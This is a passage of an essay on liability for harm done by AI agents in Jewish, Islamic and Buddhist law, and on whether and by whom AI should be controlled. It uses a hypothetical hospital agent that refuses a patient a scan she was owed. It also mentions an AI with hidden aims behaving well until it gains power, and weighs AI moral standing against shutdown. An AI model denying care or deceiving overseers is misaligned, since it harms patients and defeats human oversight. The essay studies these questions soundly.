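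The charge that Leo XIV merely exhorts is only partly fair. In paragraph 106 he had already called for robust legal frameworks, independent oversight and "a political system that does not abdicate its responsibility". In August he asked legislators to protect users from exploitation and ensure transparency. In October he said that many of the ethical principles are already known and the lack of institutions to apply them is perhaps the most urgent problem. But he did not say in either speech which body should have the power to stop a company, or who should pay for the harm it does. Without such a body, companies can ignore him, as the makers of leaded petrol ignored doctors' warnings in 1925.

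Friedman (2026), in *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda*, would leave the task to large investors, who own a little of almost everything and so lose money if AI does widespread damage. Friedman has a commercial interest in the idea, having co-founded Novata, which sells data services to investors. The idea fits Leo's view that those who finance a technology help to shape it. But investors answer to their clients, and harm to people who own nothing, like the farm workers who can't get a loan, might never affect investors' returns.

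## How Jewish, Islamic and Buddhist ethics treat harm done through a machine

Leo XIV left open who should pay when an AI system does harm. Jewish and Muslim jurists have argued about similar questions for more than a thousand years, because oxen, fires and wells injure people and nobody can sensibly blame them. Buddhist monks also have rules for such cases. All three traditions discuss the same accident, in which somebody digs a hole and a person or an animal falls in.

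- Under Exodus 21, whoever leaves a pit uncovered pays for the ox or donkey that falls into it.
- Under classical Islamic law, someone who digs a well in a public road without permission pays for what falls in. If another person pushed it in, the pusher pays instead.
- Under the Buddhist monastic code, a monk who digs a pit so that someone will fall in and die must leave the order if someone does. If he never meant to hurt anyone, he has not broken the rule against killing.

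Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent decide who gets an urgent heart scan. A manager has told it to cut scans by a tenth. The agent turns down a woman who should have had a scan under the hospital's own guidelines. Nobody at the hospital reads the refusal, and a month later she has a heart attack that treatment would probably have prevented.

### Sending someone else to do wrong

In Jewish law, or halakhah, a person can appoint an agent to buy goods or even to get married on her behalf, and the agent's act counts as hers. The Talmud, the main collection of early rabbinic debate, makes an exception for wrongdoing. If Reuben sends Simon to steal an ox, Simon is the thief, because he should have obeyed God instead of Reuben. Reuben did wrong by leading him into it, but Simon has to pay.

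Taken alone, this rule would let the hospital manager blame the agent. But two rabbis limited it while discussing whether a person can steal through her courtyard. (Under Talmudic law, things that seem ownerless can become hers when they land there, and some turn out to belong to someone else.) Ravina held that the rule protects the sender only if the agent is bound by the law, and Rav Sama held that it does so only if the agent could have refused. A courtyard is not bound by the law and cannot refuse, so its owner is liable on either view.

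Daniel Nevins, an American Conservative rabbi, applied their argument to AI in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019), a ruling that his movement's law committee approved by 18 votes to none. He reasons that a machine has neither obligations nor free will, so liability stays with the person who set it to work. Formal rulings on AI and harm are still rare. A later ruling from the American Reform movement, CCAR's *Artificial Intelligence and Authorship*, is about whether a rabbi may take credit for poems written with AI.

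The two tests may no longer give the same answer. Nevins wrote in 2019 that machines cannot refuse orders within their operating limits, but many AI models now turn down requests that their developers trained them to refuse. A user might argue that such an agent could have refused, so she is not responsible under Rav Sama's test. She would not have this excuse under Ravina's test, because no commandment binds an AI system.

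Nevins is less definite about which person is liable. He considers the designer, manufacturer, seller and user, and holds liable whoever is most responsible for the particular action, with liability shared if several people are equally responsible. In the hospital's case, the manager who set the target and the hospital that employed her would probably be liable, unless the agent failed to follow the guidelines because of a fault its maker should have found.

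An older rule about fire is more lenient. Under the Mishnah, the law collection on which the Talmud comments, someone who sends a child with fire is exempt in a human court but liable under the laws of heaven. She is morally responsible for the damage, but no court will make her pay for it. In the Talmud, Resh Lakish limits this exemption to a sender who handed over a glowing coal, which might have gone out by itself. If she handed over a flame, she has to pay. By this standard, a hospital that saw its agent break the guidelines in testing and used it anyway would be liable, like the sender who handed over a flame.

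### An ox, a wolf and a servant

An ox's owner is liable for more once he has reason to know the ox is dangerous. The first time it gores, he pays half the damage, up to the value of the ox. Once it has gored three times and witnesses have warned him, it counts as forewarned, and he pays for all the damage. Suppose the heart attack cost the patient €40,000 and the agent is worth €15,000. If this was the agent's first wrongful refusal, the hospital would owe €15,000, because half the damage, €20,000, is more than the agent is worth. After three proven wrongful refusals and a warning, the hospital would owe the full €40,000.

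Unlike oxen, AI agents come in identical copies. If copies at three hospitals have each wrongly refused one patient, no hospital has seen more than one mistake, but all the copies share the tendency. In the Mishnah, wolves, lions and some other wild animals count as forewarned from the start, because everyone knows what their kind does. A model with a public record of wrongful refusals could likewise count as forewarned at every hospital that installed it.

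On the accepted view, the payment for a first goring is a fine, and someone who admits to the act does not owe it. Nevins points out that the owner of a self-driving car who reported its accident might therefore pay nothing. This would encourage the kind of prompt disclosure that Australia did not get from OpenAI, but the victim would bear the cost.

Talmudic law also contains an exemption that AI companies might want to claim. Owners paid for damage done by their oxen but not by their slaves. In the Mishnah the Sadducees, a rival Jewish group, object that this is backwards, since owners had to make their slaves, but not their oxen, keep the commandments. The Pharisees reply that slaves have intelligence, and that if owners were liable, an angry slave could burn a neighbour's grain to ruin his master.

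Grossman (2024), in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*, suggests that this reasoning could excuse the owner of a truly intelligent AI, because the AI might do damage to punish her. Grossman, who has served as a judge in rabbinical courts, also sees no technical basis for holding the AI's creator liable once someone else has custody of it. But he counters with the practical argument that if nobody pays for the damage, nobody has an incentive to make AI safe.

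Jewish Vues' *AI and Bava Kamma* links the question to a dispute over whether owners' exemption from paying for damage by their servants is biblical or rabbinic. Meir Auerbach, a nineteenth-century rabbi, held that biblical law makes owners pay and that the rabbis later excused them to prevent mischief. The rabbis presumably did not mean to excuse the owners of AI, who would have to pay. Avraham Karelitz, writing in the twentieth century, held that biblical law never made owners pay for servants, which might excuse the owners of AI too.

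The exemption suits AI badly on either view. A slave owed the debt himself and had to pay it if he was ever freed, but an AI agent has no prospect of being freed or earning wages. The exemption would also make a hospital pay for an agent's mistakes only if the agent was stupid, so patients would lose their claim as the technology improved.

Jewish jurists considered what an artificial being is when they discussed the golem, a man whom a sage makes by mystical means. Tzvi Ashkenazi, who died in 1718, asked whether a golem could be one of the ten people needed for communal prayer and decided it could not. His son Jacob Emden called it an animal in human form. Under that classification, the rules about oxen would apply. Student (2025) calls the golem analogy incomplete but useful for finding the right questions.

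### Harm at one remove

When a patient is refused a scan, the disease causes the injury and the refusal leaves it untreated. In halakhah, such indirect causation is *grama*, and courts generally do not make anyone pay for it. They do enforce payment for a narrower class called *garmi*, but authorities have never agreed on how to tell the two apart. Nevins reports that negligence usually counts as *garmi* only if the damage is direct, immediate and certain.

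In 2018 two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, used this distinction, among other arguments, to excuse the user of a self-driving car from paying for its accidents. Nevins admires their work but worries about the consequences of such reasoning. He quotes Aharon Lichtenstein, a leading Orthodox teacher, who feared that "a skilled and brilliant thief could commit a perfect crime" by using a sufficiently indirect mechanism. Nevins tentatively follows Lichtenstein's suggestion that rabbis should be lenient about technology in ritual matters, such as using smart appliances on the Sabbath, and stricter where other people could get hurt.

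A medieval French authority known as Ritzba thought *garmi* was simply a penalty the rabbis had imposed on common types of indirect damage, a view that allows a stricter rule. The Israeli rabbi Asher Weiss relied on this view in a case about bounced cheques, because most damage in a modern economy is indirect. Jewish Vues' *AI, Golem and Frankenstein's Monster* extends the argument to AI and would make owners pay for harm that is "typical and foreseeable".

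Grossman reports that some authorities refuse to go beyond the Talmud's examples. If they are right, the patient may have no claim in a rabbinical court for her heart attack. But Grossman also describes a case in which an obstetrician's negligence left a baby disabled. Mendel Shafran, an Israeli rabbinical judge, let the family sue in a secular court, which could award more than halakhah allows. He reasoned that doctors could otherwise treat observant Jews carelessly without paying for the harm. The patient could make the same argument about hospitals and their software.

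Nevins would have tried to prevent the refusal. He rules that only people may make life-and-death decisions, in medicine as well as in war, so a doctor should have reviewed it. In *And you shall be like God, knowing good and evil*, the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham instead attributes much of the dread of such machines to a phobia about losing human sovereignty, and expects that machines will sometimes decide better than people. The hospital may also have gone wrong when it bought the agent. Michael Knopf applies the Jewish rule against aiding wrongdoing to AI's customers, and says they should find another seller if the first one's answers give them grounds for concern.

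### The bird and the open cage

In Islamic law, people become accountable before God when they reach maturity with a sound mind. A well-known saying of Muhammad exempts sleepers, children and the insane for as long as their condition lasts. An AI agent would be permanently exempt. The Qur'an describes human beings as God's trustees on earth. In one verse, God offers a trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse it, and human beings take it on. On this view, a hospital manager holds her power on trust, so she will still have to account for any work she hands over.

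Under classical Islamic rules, a child who breaks a neighbour's jar has not sinned, but compensation still comes out of the child's own property. Sitiris and Busari (2024), in *The Legal Capacity (Al-Ahliyyah) of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Jurisprudential Perspective*, describe legal capacity as what allows a legal person to have duties and to sue or be sued. A child has enough legal capacity to own things and owe money. Because an AI agent owns nothing, jurists have to look for a person or an institution to pay.

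Islamic jurists start by asking who did the harm directly and who caused it indirectly. The Ottoman Empire set out one school's rules on this in the Mejelle of 1869. Stanford Law School's *Civil Responsibility* (2018) describes the Mejelle as more a digest of opinion than a legal code. Under its rules, someone who destroys property directly must pay even if it was an accident, while someone who causes a loss indirectly pays only if they acted deliberately or had no right to do what they did. If both are involved, the direct doer pays. For example, if one person digs a well and another pushes someone into it, the person who pushed pays.

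The last rule gives no useful answer if the direct doer is a machine. Jordan's state fatwa office, the General Iftaa Department, accepts in *Liability for Errors Resulting from Artificial Intelligence* that a robot able to make certain decisions is more than an ordinary tool. It concludes that whether the controller or the programmer is criminally liable depends on the circumstances.

Medieval jurists had discussed a closer precedent, in which someone opens another person's cage and the bird flies away. The bird causes the loss directly but cannot pay, so only the person who opened the cage could be held liable. Maliki and Hanbali jurists made him pay. Many Shafi'i jurists made him pay only if the bird left at once, reasoning that a bird that stayed a while before leaving had gone by its own choice. Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, excused him either way. Under the Shafi'i rule,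 the hospital might escape liability because its agent had worked alone for months before it refused the patient.

The rules on animals would help her more. In another saying, Muhammad waives liability for harm that animals do, and *The Liability of Non-Human Acts (Al-'Ajma' Jubar)* reviews how the four Sunni schools apply it. Three of them make the owner pay for crops his animals eat at night but not by day, because farmers are supposed to guard their fields by day and owners are supposed to pen their animals at night. The loss falls on whoever should have been watching, and since the patient had no way to watch the hospital's software, the hospital is in the position of the owner at night. Under the Mejelle, an owner also pays if his bull was known to gore and a neighbour had warned him to tie it up, much as in Exodus.

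Scholars disagree about whether a hospital that took proper care would owe anything to a patient harmed by its AI system. *Strict Liability in the Islamic Law of Tort* (2021) argues that Islamic law already contains strict liability and that jurists should develop it further. If so, the patient might not need to show that the hospital was careless. *Islamic ethico-legal perspectives on medical accountability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) considers liability for the medical team, the institution that licenses the system and the developers. *Assessment of Criminal Liability for Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Situations*, a study of Iranian law, criticizes "legislative paralysis" and calls for new legislation and flexible readings of the rules on indirect causation.

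The most authoritative international body to address AI has not settled the matter. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy brings together jurists from the member states of the Organization of Islamic Cooperation. In May 2025 it ruled that developing and using AI is permissible on six conditions. As set out in the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI must

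- have a lawful purpose, lawful funding and lawful outcomes;
- bring benefit and prevent harm;
- not insult religions or their symbols;
- protect information, rights and freedoms;
- not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation;
- be used honestly, with proper documentation and transparency.

The hospital probably broke the second condition and perhaps the sixth, but the resolution does not specify who pays when someone breaks one. It recommends studying whether AI could have legal personality, a question on which Leo XIV has already taken a position. Governments have endorsed a broader text, the *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), from ICESCO, an Islamic counterpart to UNESCO. According to the charter, 53 ICESCO member countries approved it in March 2025.

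### When nobody meant it

Buddhist ethics begins with the mind of the person who acts. In an early discourse, the Buddha defines karma, action that shapes the future of whoever does it, as intention. A traditional commentary illustrates this with Cakkhupala, a blind monk who crushed insects as he walked. Other monks complained, but the Buddha said that Cakkhupala had done no wrong because he had not seen the insects and had not intended to kill them.

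An AI agent that has no intentions of this kind produces no karma, however much harm it does. The people around it do have intentions, and the monastic code has rules about acting through others. If one monk tells another to kill someone and he does, both must leave the monkhood. If the second monk kills the wrong person, only he is guilty, because he departed from his instructions. When a machine departs from its instructions, no one is guilty in the way the second monk is. If the manager wanted to cut only unnecessary scans, the refusal may not count as anyone's act. Of the three traditions, Buddhism comes closest to Matthias's responsibility gap.

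Buddhists can still criticise her for being heedless, since the Buddha's last words urged his followers to strive without heedlessness. *The Questions of King Milinda*, a dialogue between a Greek king and the monk Nagasena, goes further. In it, Nagasena claims that someone who does wrong unknowingly is worse off than someone who does it knowingly, just as a person who picks up a red-hot iron ball is burned worse if they don't know it is hot. This seems to contradict the story of Cakkhupala. Interpreters often reconcile the two by taking Nagasena to mean people who do not realise that what they are doing is wrong. On that reading, a manager who saw nothing wrong with denying care to meet a target would be worse off than one who felt guilty about it.

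Peter Hershock, an American philosopher, looks beyond the individual act. In *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021), he describes karma as a match between people's lasting values and intentions and the kinds of situation they go on to face. He distinguishes tools, which a person can put down, from technologies, which shape the conditions of everyone's life and nobody can simply leave. AI can widely spread whatever values people give it. In the hospital, one manager's wish to save money shapes thousands of decisions, and on this view the remedy is to change what she and her employers care about. This explains well how such a target causes harm, but it spreads responsibility over so many people that the patient might not know whom to approach.

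The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom gives her a more practical standard. In *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020) he argues that good AI must combine technical and ethical excellence, and that its makers should aim to relieve suffering. An agent that met its target by leaving sick people untreated would fail this standard, whatever anyone had intended. He calls the ideal "machine enlightenment" and allows that machines might one day reach it. Buddhists hold that human beings have no permanent self either, so lacking one would not rule machines out. The roboticist Masahiro Mori had gone further in *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974), arguing that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential for awakening. Other Buddhists would reply that karma requires a mind that feels and intends, and that nobody has shown software has one.

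### Who answers to the patient

| | Who answers | Ground | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish law | The hospital, perhaps with the agent's maker | The agent has no obligations of its own, so those who set it to work remain liable | Whether a court can enforce payment for indirect harm |
| Islamic law | The hospital, if it wrongly left the agent unwatched | It caused the harm indirectly, and the direct doer cannot pay | Whether the hospital must have been at fault |
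| Buddhist ethics | The manager, and others whose intentions shaped the target | Intention makes an act one's own | Whether a harm nobody intended is anyone's act |

If the manager knew that the agent was ignoring the guidelines and left it running, she would be responsible under all three traditions. The traditions differ more if the hospital had tested the agent thoroughly and never received a complaint. A rabbinical court that treated the agent as an ox might still award part of the damage. An Islamic court would probably award nothing unless it accepted strict liability. A Buddhist might find no wrongdoing but would still expect the hospital to show compassion by helping the person harmed. Karma is not a system of compensation, and Buddhist-majority countries leave compensation to ordinary law.

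### The Rome Call

Members of all three traditions have signed the *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace signed it in January 2023. Religious leaders from Asia, including Buddhists, signed it in Hiroshima in July 2024.

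The signatories agreed on six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Transparency means that AI systems must in principle be explainable. Responsibility applies to those who design and deploy them. The text also proposes a duty to explain a system's purpose as well as its criteria. The hospital would therefore have to tell the patient about its target for cutting scans, which she could not have guessed from the refusal.

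People of different faiths could sign partly because the principles do not depend on any one account of blame. People can accept them whether they think responsibility follows from ownership or from intention. But the *Rome Call* does not settle whether the hospital or the agent's maker should pay for the heart attack. It also sets up no court, so a company that breaks it after signing risks little more than embarrassment.

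## Whether human control is the right aim, and whose control it should be

The legal and religious rules for harm done by AI mostly assume that people should be in charge of it. That assumption needs a reason, because the reason determines when people may give up control. If control matters only because it keeps people safe, they should hand it to machines as soon as machines are safer. If it also matters for its own sake, they may have grounds to keep it even if that leaves them somewhat less safe.

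### What control is good for

Most arguments for controlling AI treat control as a means of limiting harm. If people can stop and correct a system, they can limit the damage when it goes wrong and keep it from repeating the mistake. But more control is not always safer. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem*, borrows the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's example of a self-driving car that obeys every spoken order. If a passenger tells it to stop on a motorway, it stops abruptly in traffic and may cause a major crash.

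Nyholm argues that control can also be good in itself. The Stoics valued self-control as part of virtue, and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron treats it as part of human dignity. Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that a dignified life requires, and one of them is control over one's environment, which includes taking part in politics and owning property. Control over another adult is usually bad in itself, and slavery is the extreme case.

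Nyholm suggests that a person who pursues her goals through an AI system extends her own agency into it. On this view, controlling the system is a form of self-control, and losing control of it is a little like getting drunk and losing control of a car. The view fits the head of the research group, whose secretary agent writes letters on her behalf.

The idea that controlling AI is a form of self-control fits organisations less well. Nyholm thinks that a hospital or police force that controls its AI may show a collective kind of self-control. But a benefits office with complete control of the AI that judges its claims also has more power over the claimants, who experience this as control by somebody else. They could instead value, for its own sake, a share in deciding how the office treats people, which is the kind of control Nussbaum describes.

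### If AI came to judge better than people

Suppose mistakes by human ambulance dispatchers cause 200 deaths a year, and an AI system's mistakes would cause half as many. Keeping the dispatchers in charge would then mean 100 more deaths a year than switching to the AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) attributes to Amodei and others the view that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person. Supporters of this view draw a comparison with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

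The blogger Scott Alexander goes further. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes him as saying that he would let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned.

It is hard to demonstrate that a machine is safer, even for ambulances. Human dispatchers make different mistakes from one another, but one AI system might answer every call in the country, so a hidden fault could affect all of them at once. Suppose such a fault would kill 5,000 people before anyone put it right, and let *p* be the chance of it in any year. On average, the AI saves lives only if

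5,000*p* < 100, or equivalently *p* < 0.02

It would take about 150 years without such a fault to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance of one is below 2 per cent, because 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. Running the same software in 150 cities for one year would be a poor substitute, because a fault triggered only by some future event would stay hidden in all of them.

The calculation changes if people can take over again. If staff could notice the fault and switch the system off in time to limit the deaths to 500, the service could accept up to a 20 per cent chance of the fault each year. Dispatchers would not have to decide every call, but enough of them would have to stay in practice to take over. The lives at stake are therefore a good reason to let AI make many decisions, but not to give up the ability to take them back.

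An AI's ability to run a society would be much harder to verify than its ability to drive. Teslo doubts that people could ever establish that an AI was benevolent enough to be trusted with running a society. Good policies can't be counted the way road deaths can. If an AI closed a village school to pay for hip operations, people would have to agree on what the school was worth before they could say whether the AI had judged well. An AI with hidden aims might also behave perfectly until it was in charge.

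Even a proven better judge would not automatically have the right to rule. The political philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A financial adviser may know exactly what a client should do with her savings, but that does not entitle him to take over her bank account. Legitimate governments can still delegate a good deal of power. Parliaments, for instance, let central banks set interest rates and can pass a law to take that power back. A permanent handover is different because it would bind people not yet born, who could never reverse it.

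Deciding for oneself may also have value even when someone else would decide better. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill thought that people under a perfectly good despot would become passive, because they would have no say in their common affairs and so little reason to think about them.

This argument covers fewer cases than it seems to. It gives a patient a reason to choose her own treatment, even against the AI's advice, but it doesn't give her surgeon a reason to overrule a more accurate machine, because she is the one who would suffer from the surgeon's mistakes. Similarly, someone waiting for an ambulance gains no self-government when a human, rather than a machine, sends it to the wrong street.

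### The dispute between Axios and Dario Amodei

On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios published Mills's report that people inside Anthropic commonly believed humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person). People familiar with internal discussions described a consensus among some employees. Mills also cited a slide from several years earlier, disclosed in litigation, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei had told the *New York Times* in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI.

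But the article also reported that Amodei had said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson pointed out that he had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question with old arguments about autocracy, saying that a central authority might decide more efficiently but that this would not justify giving up self-determination. He opposes letting AI govern but is more favourable to letting it do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.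 Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that in many such cases automation "will save a lot of lives". He would slow or stop some other uses, including AI that develops more powerful AI with too little supervision.

Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his previous remarks, while Castro writes that he pointed to earlier essays and interviews. Both could be true if he cited his general support for democratic oversight without addressing the remarks in the article.

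The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. Amodei accepts that AI should make some decisions but rejects the surrender of free will. Critics told Axios that accepting the first would lead to the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls the article's framing uncharitable, since anyone who uses a coding agent already lets it decide some things. He also finds Amodei's reply consistent with his public record. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is still reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

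A passage in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is awkward for his defence. It describes an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Amodei offered this as one possibility, and said the AI's judgement could derive from human values. But distributing resources is much closer to governing than designing a drug is.

An AI system can also end up governing by carrying out many separate tasks. If one handled two million benefits claims, its interpretation of "unable to work" would in effect be the country's policy. People could gradually lose influence this way, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, without anyone deciding to hand it over. To keep control of the policy, the minister in charge would have to check that the AI's decisions changed whenever she changed the definition.

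Other executives publicly rejected a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said nobody should be content with one, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called the idea terrible. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

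Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, thinks that much of the industry has silently accepted that AI will replace people as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people accept this because they find it "inevitable", not because they think it is good. Mowshowitz also dislikes the prospect, but the only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligent AI. If that is right, demanding permanent human control means demanding that some systems never be built.

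### If controlling AI could wrong it

A being has moral standing if its interests matter for its own sake. A baby has moral standing, although it is not a moral agent. If an AI system had moral standing, people might wrong it by controlling it.

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza defended this possibility in 2015. They start from the principle that two beings can deserve different treatment only if they differ in some relevant way. An AI could in principle think and feel just as a human does. Being made of silicon or built by an engineer is not a relevant difference, so such an AI would deserve similar consideration.

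Nyholm accepts that a robot with a humanlike mind might be a moral person, but doubts that such a robot will ever exist. If one did, people would face what he calls a control dilemma, because losing control of the robot might be unsafe and keeping control of it might be wrong.

Building AI that wants people to control it may not make that control right. In a 2020 paper, Schwitzgebel and Garza object to creating beings with human moral standing that cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their makers. They think such beings should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those their makers chose. By that standard, training an AI never to undermine human oversight would be troubling if the AI had the moral standing of a person, but not if it had none.

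Other writers reject the premise. Leo XIV denies that machines have any experiences. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that people should regard robots as property and should not build any to which they would have obligations. Nyholm thinks that complete control over even a mindless robot is problematic if the robot looks human, because it symbolises control over a person. That worry seems weaker, since an actor who plays a slaveholder also represents control over a person and does no wrong.

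Moral standing does not exempt anyone from control, so the control dilemma is less severe than it looks. Surgeons, soldiers and prime ministers all have moral standing, and other people can still suspend, arrest or dismiss them. According to the political philosopher Philip Pettit, people are unfree when they live under a power they have no effective way to check, which he calls domination. An AI with moral standing might therefore have a claim to some protection, such as a rule that its owner must not delete it when a pause would do. If people could restart it exactly where it left off, a pause might do it very little harm. People could keep the off switch while they had no reliable way to tell whether the AI was safe, but that reason would weaken if they gained one.

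Nobody yet knows how to establish whether an AI system has moral standing, and a mistake in either direction could be serious. People might hesitate to stop a program that was doing harm if they mistook it for a person, or mistreat a million copies of a feeling being if they mistook it for a program.

Schwitzgebel and Garza advise developers not to create AI whose moral standing is unclear, and to design systems so that users' reactions match the systems' actual moral standing. Today's chatbots seem to fall short of the second rule. In Miller's (2026) interview, *AI ethicist Sven Nyholm discusses authorship, consciousness, and governing smart machines*, Nyholm describes people who treat a chatbot as a friend and then use it as a tool to write a student essay. He and Bryson disagree with Schwitzgebel and Garza about what machines are likely to become, but all four would prefer that developers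 not build machines that create the dilemma.

### Which humans should have control

Even if humans should control AI, they do not all want the same things from it. The main candidates for control have different strengths.

| Who has control | What they do best | What could go wrong if nobody checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Find and correct faults in a model | A few people would choose the values that everyone's AI follows |
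| Users | Say what they want in a particular case | They could harm others, or overlook effects on them |
| States | Make rules and enforce them | They could turn AI against their own citizens |
| Publics | Decide which purposes are worth the risk | A majority could ignore a minority, or decide without knowing enough |

The first danger is that a few people will choose AI's values, which Leo XIV objected to. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, shows how a developer might limit its models without settling who should direct them. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to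 use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Outsiders could test whether models obey a ranking like this by giving an agent a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, and seeing whether it stops. But the ranking doesn't determine which human should prevail when two disagree. Suppose a company's agent notices that the finance director has been paying herself through a false supplier, and she orders it to shut down. It should probably obey, since an agent that chose which shutdown orders to accept would be dangerous. The company therefore needs a record of the order that she cannot erase, and someone other than her to read it.

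### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The conflict between developers and states reached the American courts in 2026. Anthropic had sought assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on 13 October the company asked for a rehearing.

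The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

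Both sides could claim to be defending human control. The government can argue that voters choose the people who direct the armed forces but do not choose Anthropic's executives. If a supplier could change how a model behaved during a war, commanders would not fully control their own equipment. This is a serious argument against letting a company keep a hidden veto over military operations.

This argument is weaker against letting a company state its terms openly before it sells, because a government that dislikes the terms can buy from another supplier and keep control of its army. Weapons also differ from mass surveillance. Voters might reasonably leave choices about weapons to elected leaders, but mass surveillance could give those leaders power over the voters who are supposed to control them. A company's refusal to support mass surveillance is a useful but unreliable check, because a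 new chief executive could reverse it. A law passed by Congress would last longer and bind every supplier.

### Governments together, and the public

Amodei told CBS in September that a single state might abuse AI as easily as a single company. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) reproduces the exchange, in which Amodei suggested some form of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, which he expected to take years.

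Burnham also wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will preside over in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He has indicated that international principles should come before the British AI bill that a parliamentary committee called for in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

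Burnham wants elected governments to shape AI, but the G20 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Leaving them out would make the agreement more democratic but less effective, because companies and governments would keep citing foreign rivals as a reason not to slow down. Including them seems better for setting a few shared limits, such as a ban on letting AI build more powerful AI without human supervision, but it would be a poor way to choose the values that AI systems should follow. Whatever the G20 agrees, a country that waits for it before legislating leaves its companies free to carry on as before in the meantime.

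Lovely objects that all such schemes come too late to be democratic. On this view, a legitimate process would first ask the public whether to build AI meant to replace human labour, and nobody has asked. Anthropic once helped gather about 1,000 Americans to suggest changes to the principles that guide Claude, but companies decide whether to use such advice, and the participants could not vote against building the system.

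The fact that nobody voted on electricity or the car is a weak precedent, because the first carmakers did not warn that their product might end the human species. Lovely is confident that every public would refuse, but that is only a prediction, and people might accept the technology for the sake of new medicines. One country's vote would also commit billions of people elsewhere who had no part in it. A citizens' assembly with the power to delay a project would be easier to arrange than a world referendum, and would at least put the question to people who don't profit from the project.

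### Whether to build it at all

The political theorist Elke Schwarz makes a related complaint about weapons. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) observes that more than a decade of research on the ethics of military AI has mostly led to questions about how to design responsibility into systems, write it into policy, and make systems comply with the laws of war. She considers this work important but thinks it can hollow out ethics, since "not all that is lawful is necessarily ethical". She sees responsibility as a relation between people, in which those whom a weapon may kill count as human beings and not as data points. She wants people to ask whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future.

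Her question comes before any question about compliance, and one possible answer is not to build the weapon. The theory of meaningful human control cannot by itself lead to that answer. A weapon could track its commander's reasons and leave the commander plainly responsible for every death, yet still make wars more frequent by making them easier to start. The litigation between Anthropic and the Pentagon also left her question aside. It concerned a supplier's terms and a government's response to them, so neither court had to consider whether anyone should make autonomous weapons.

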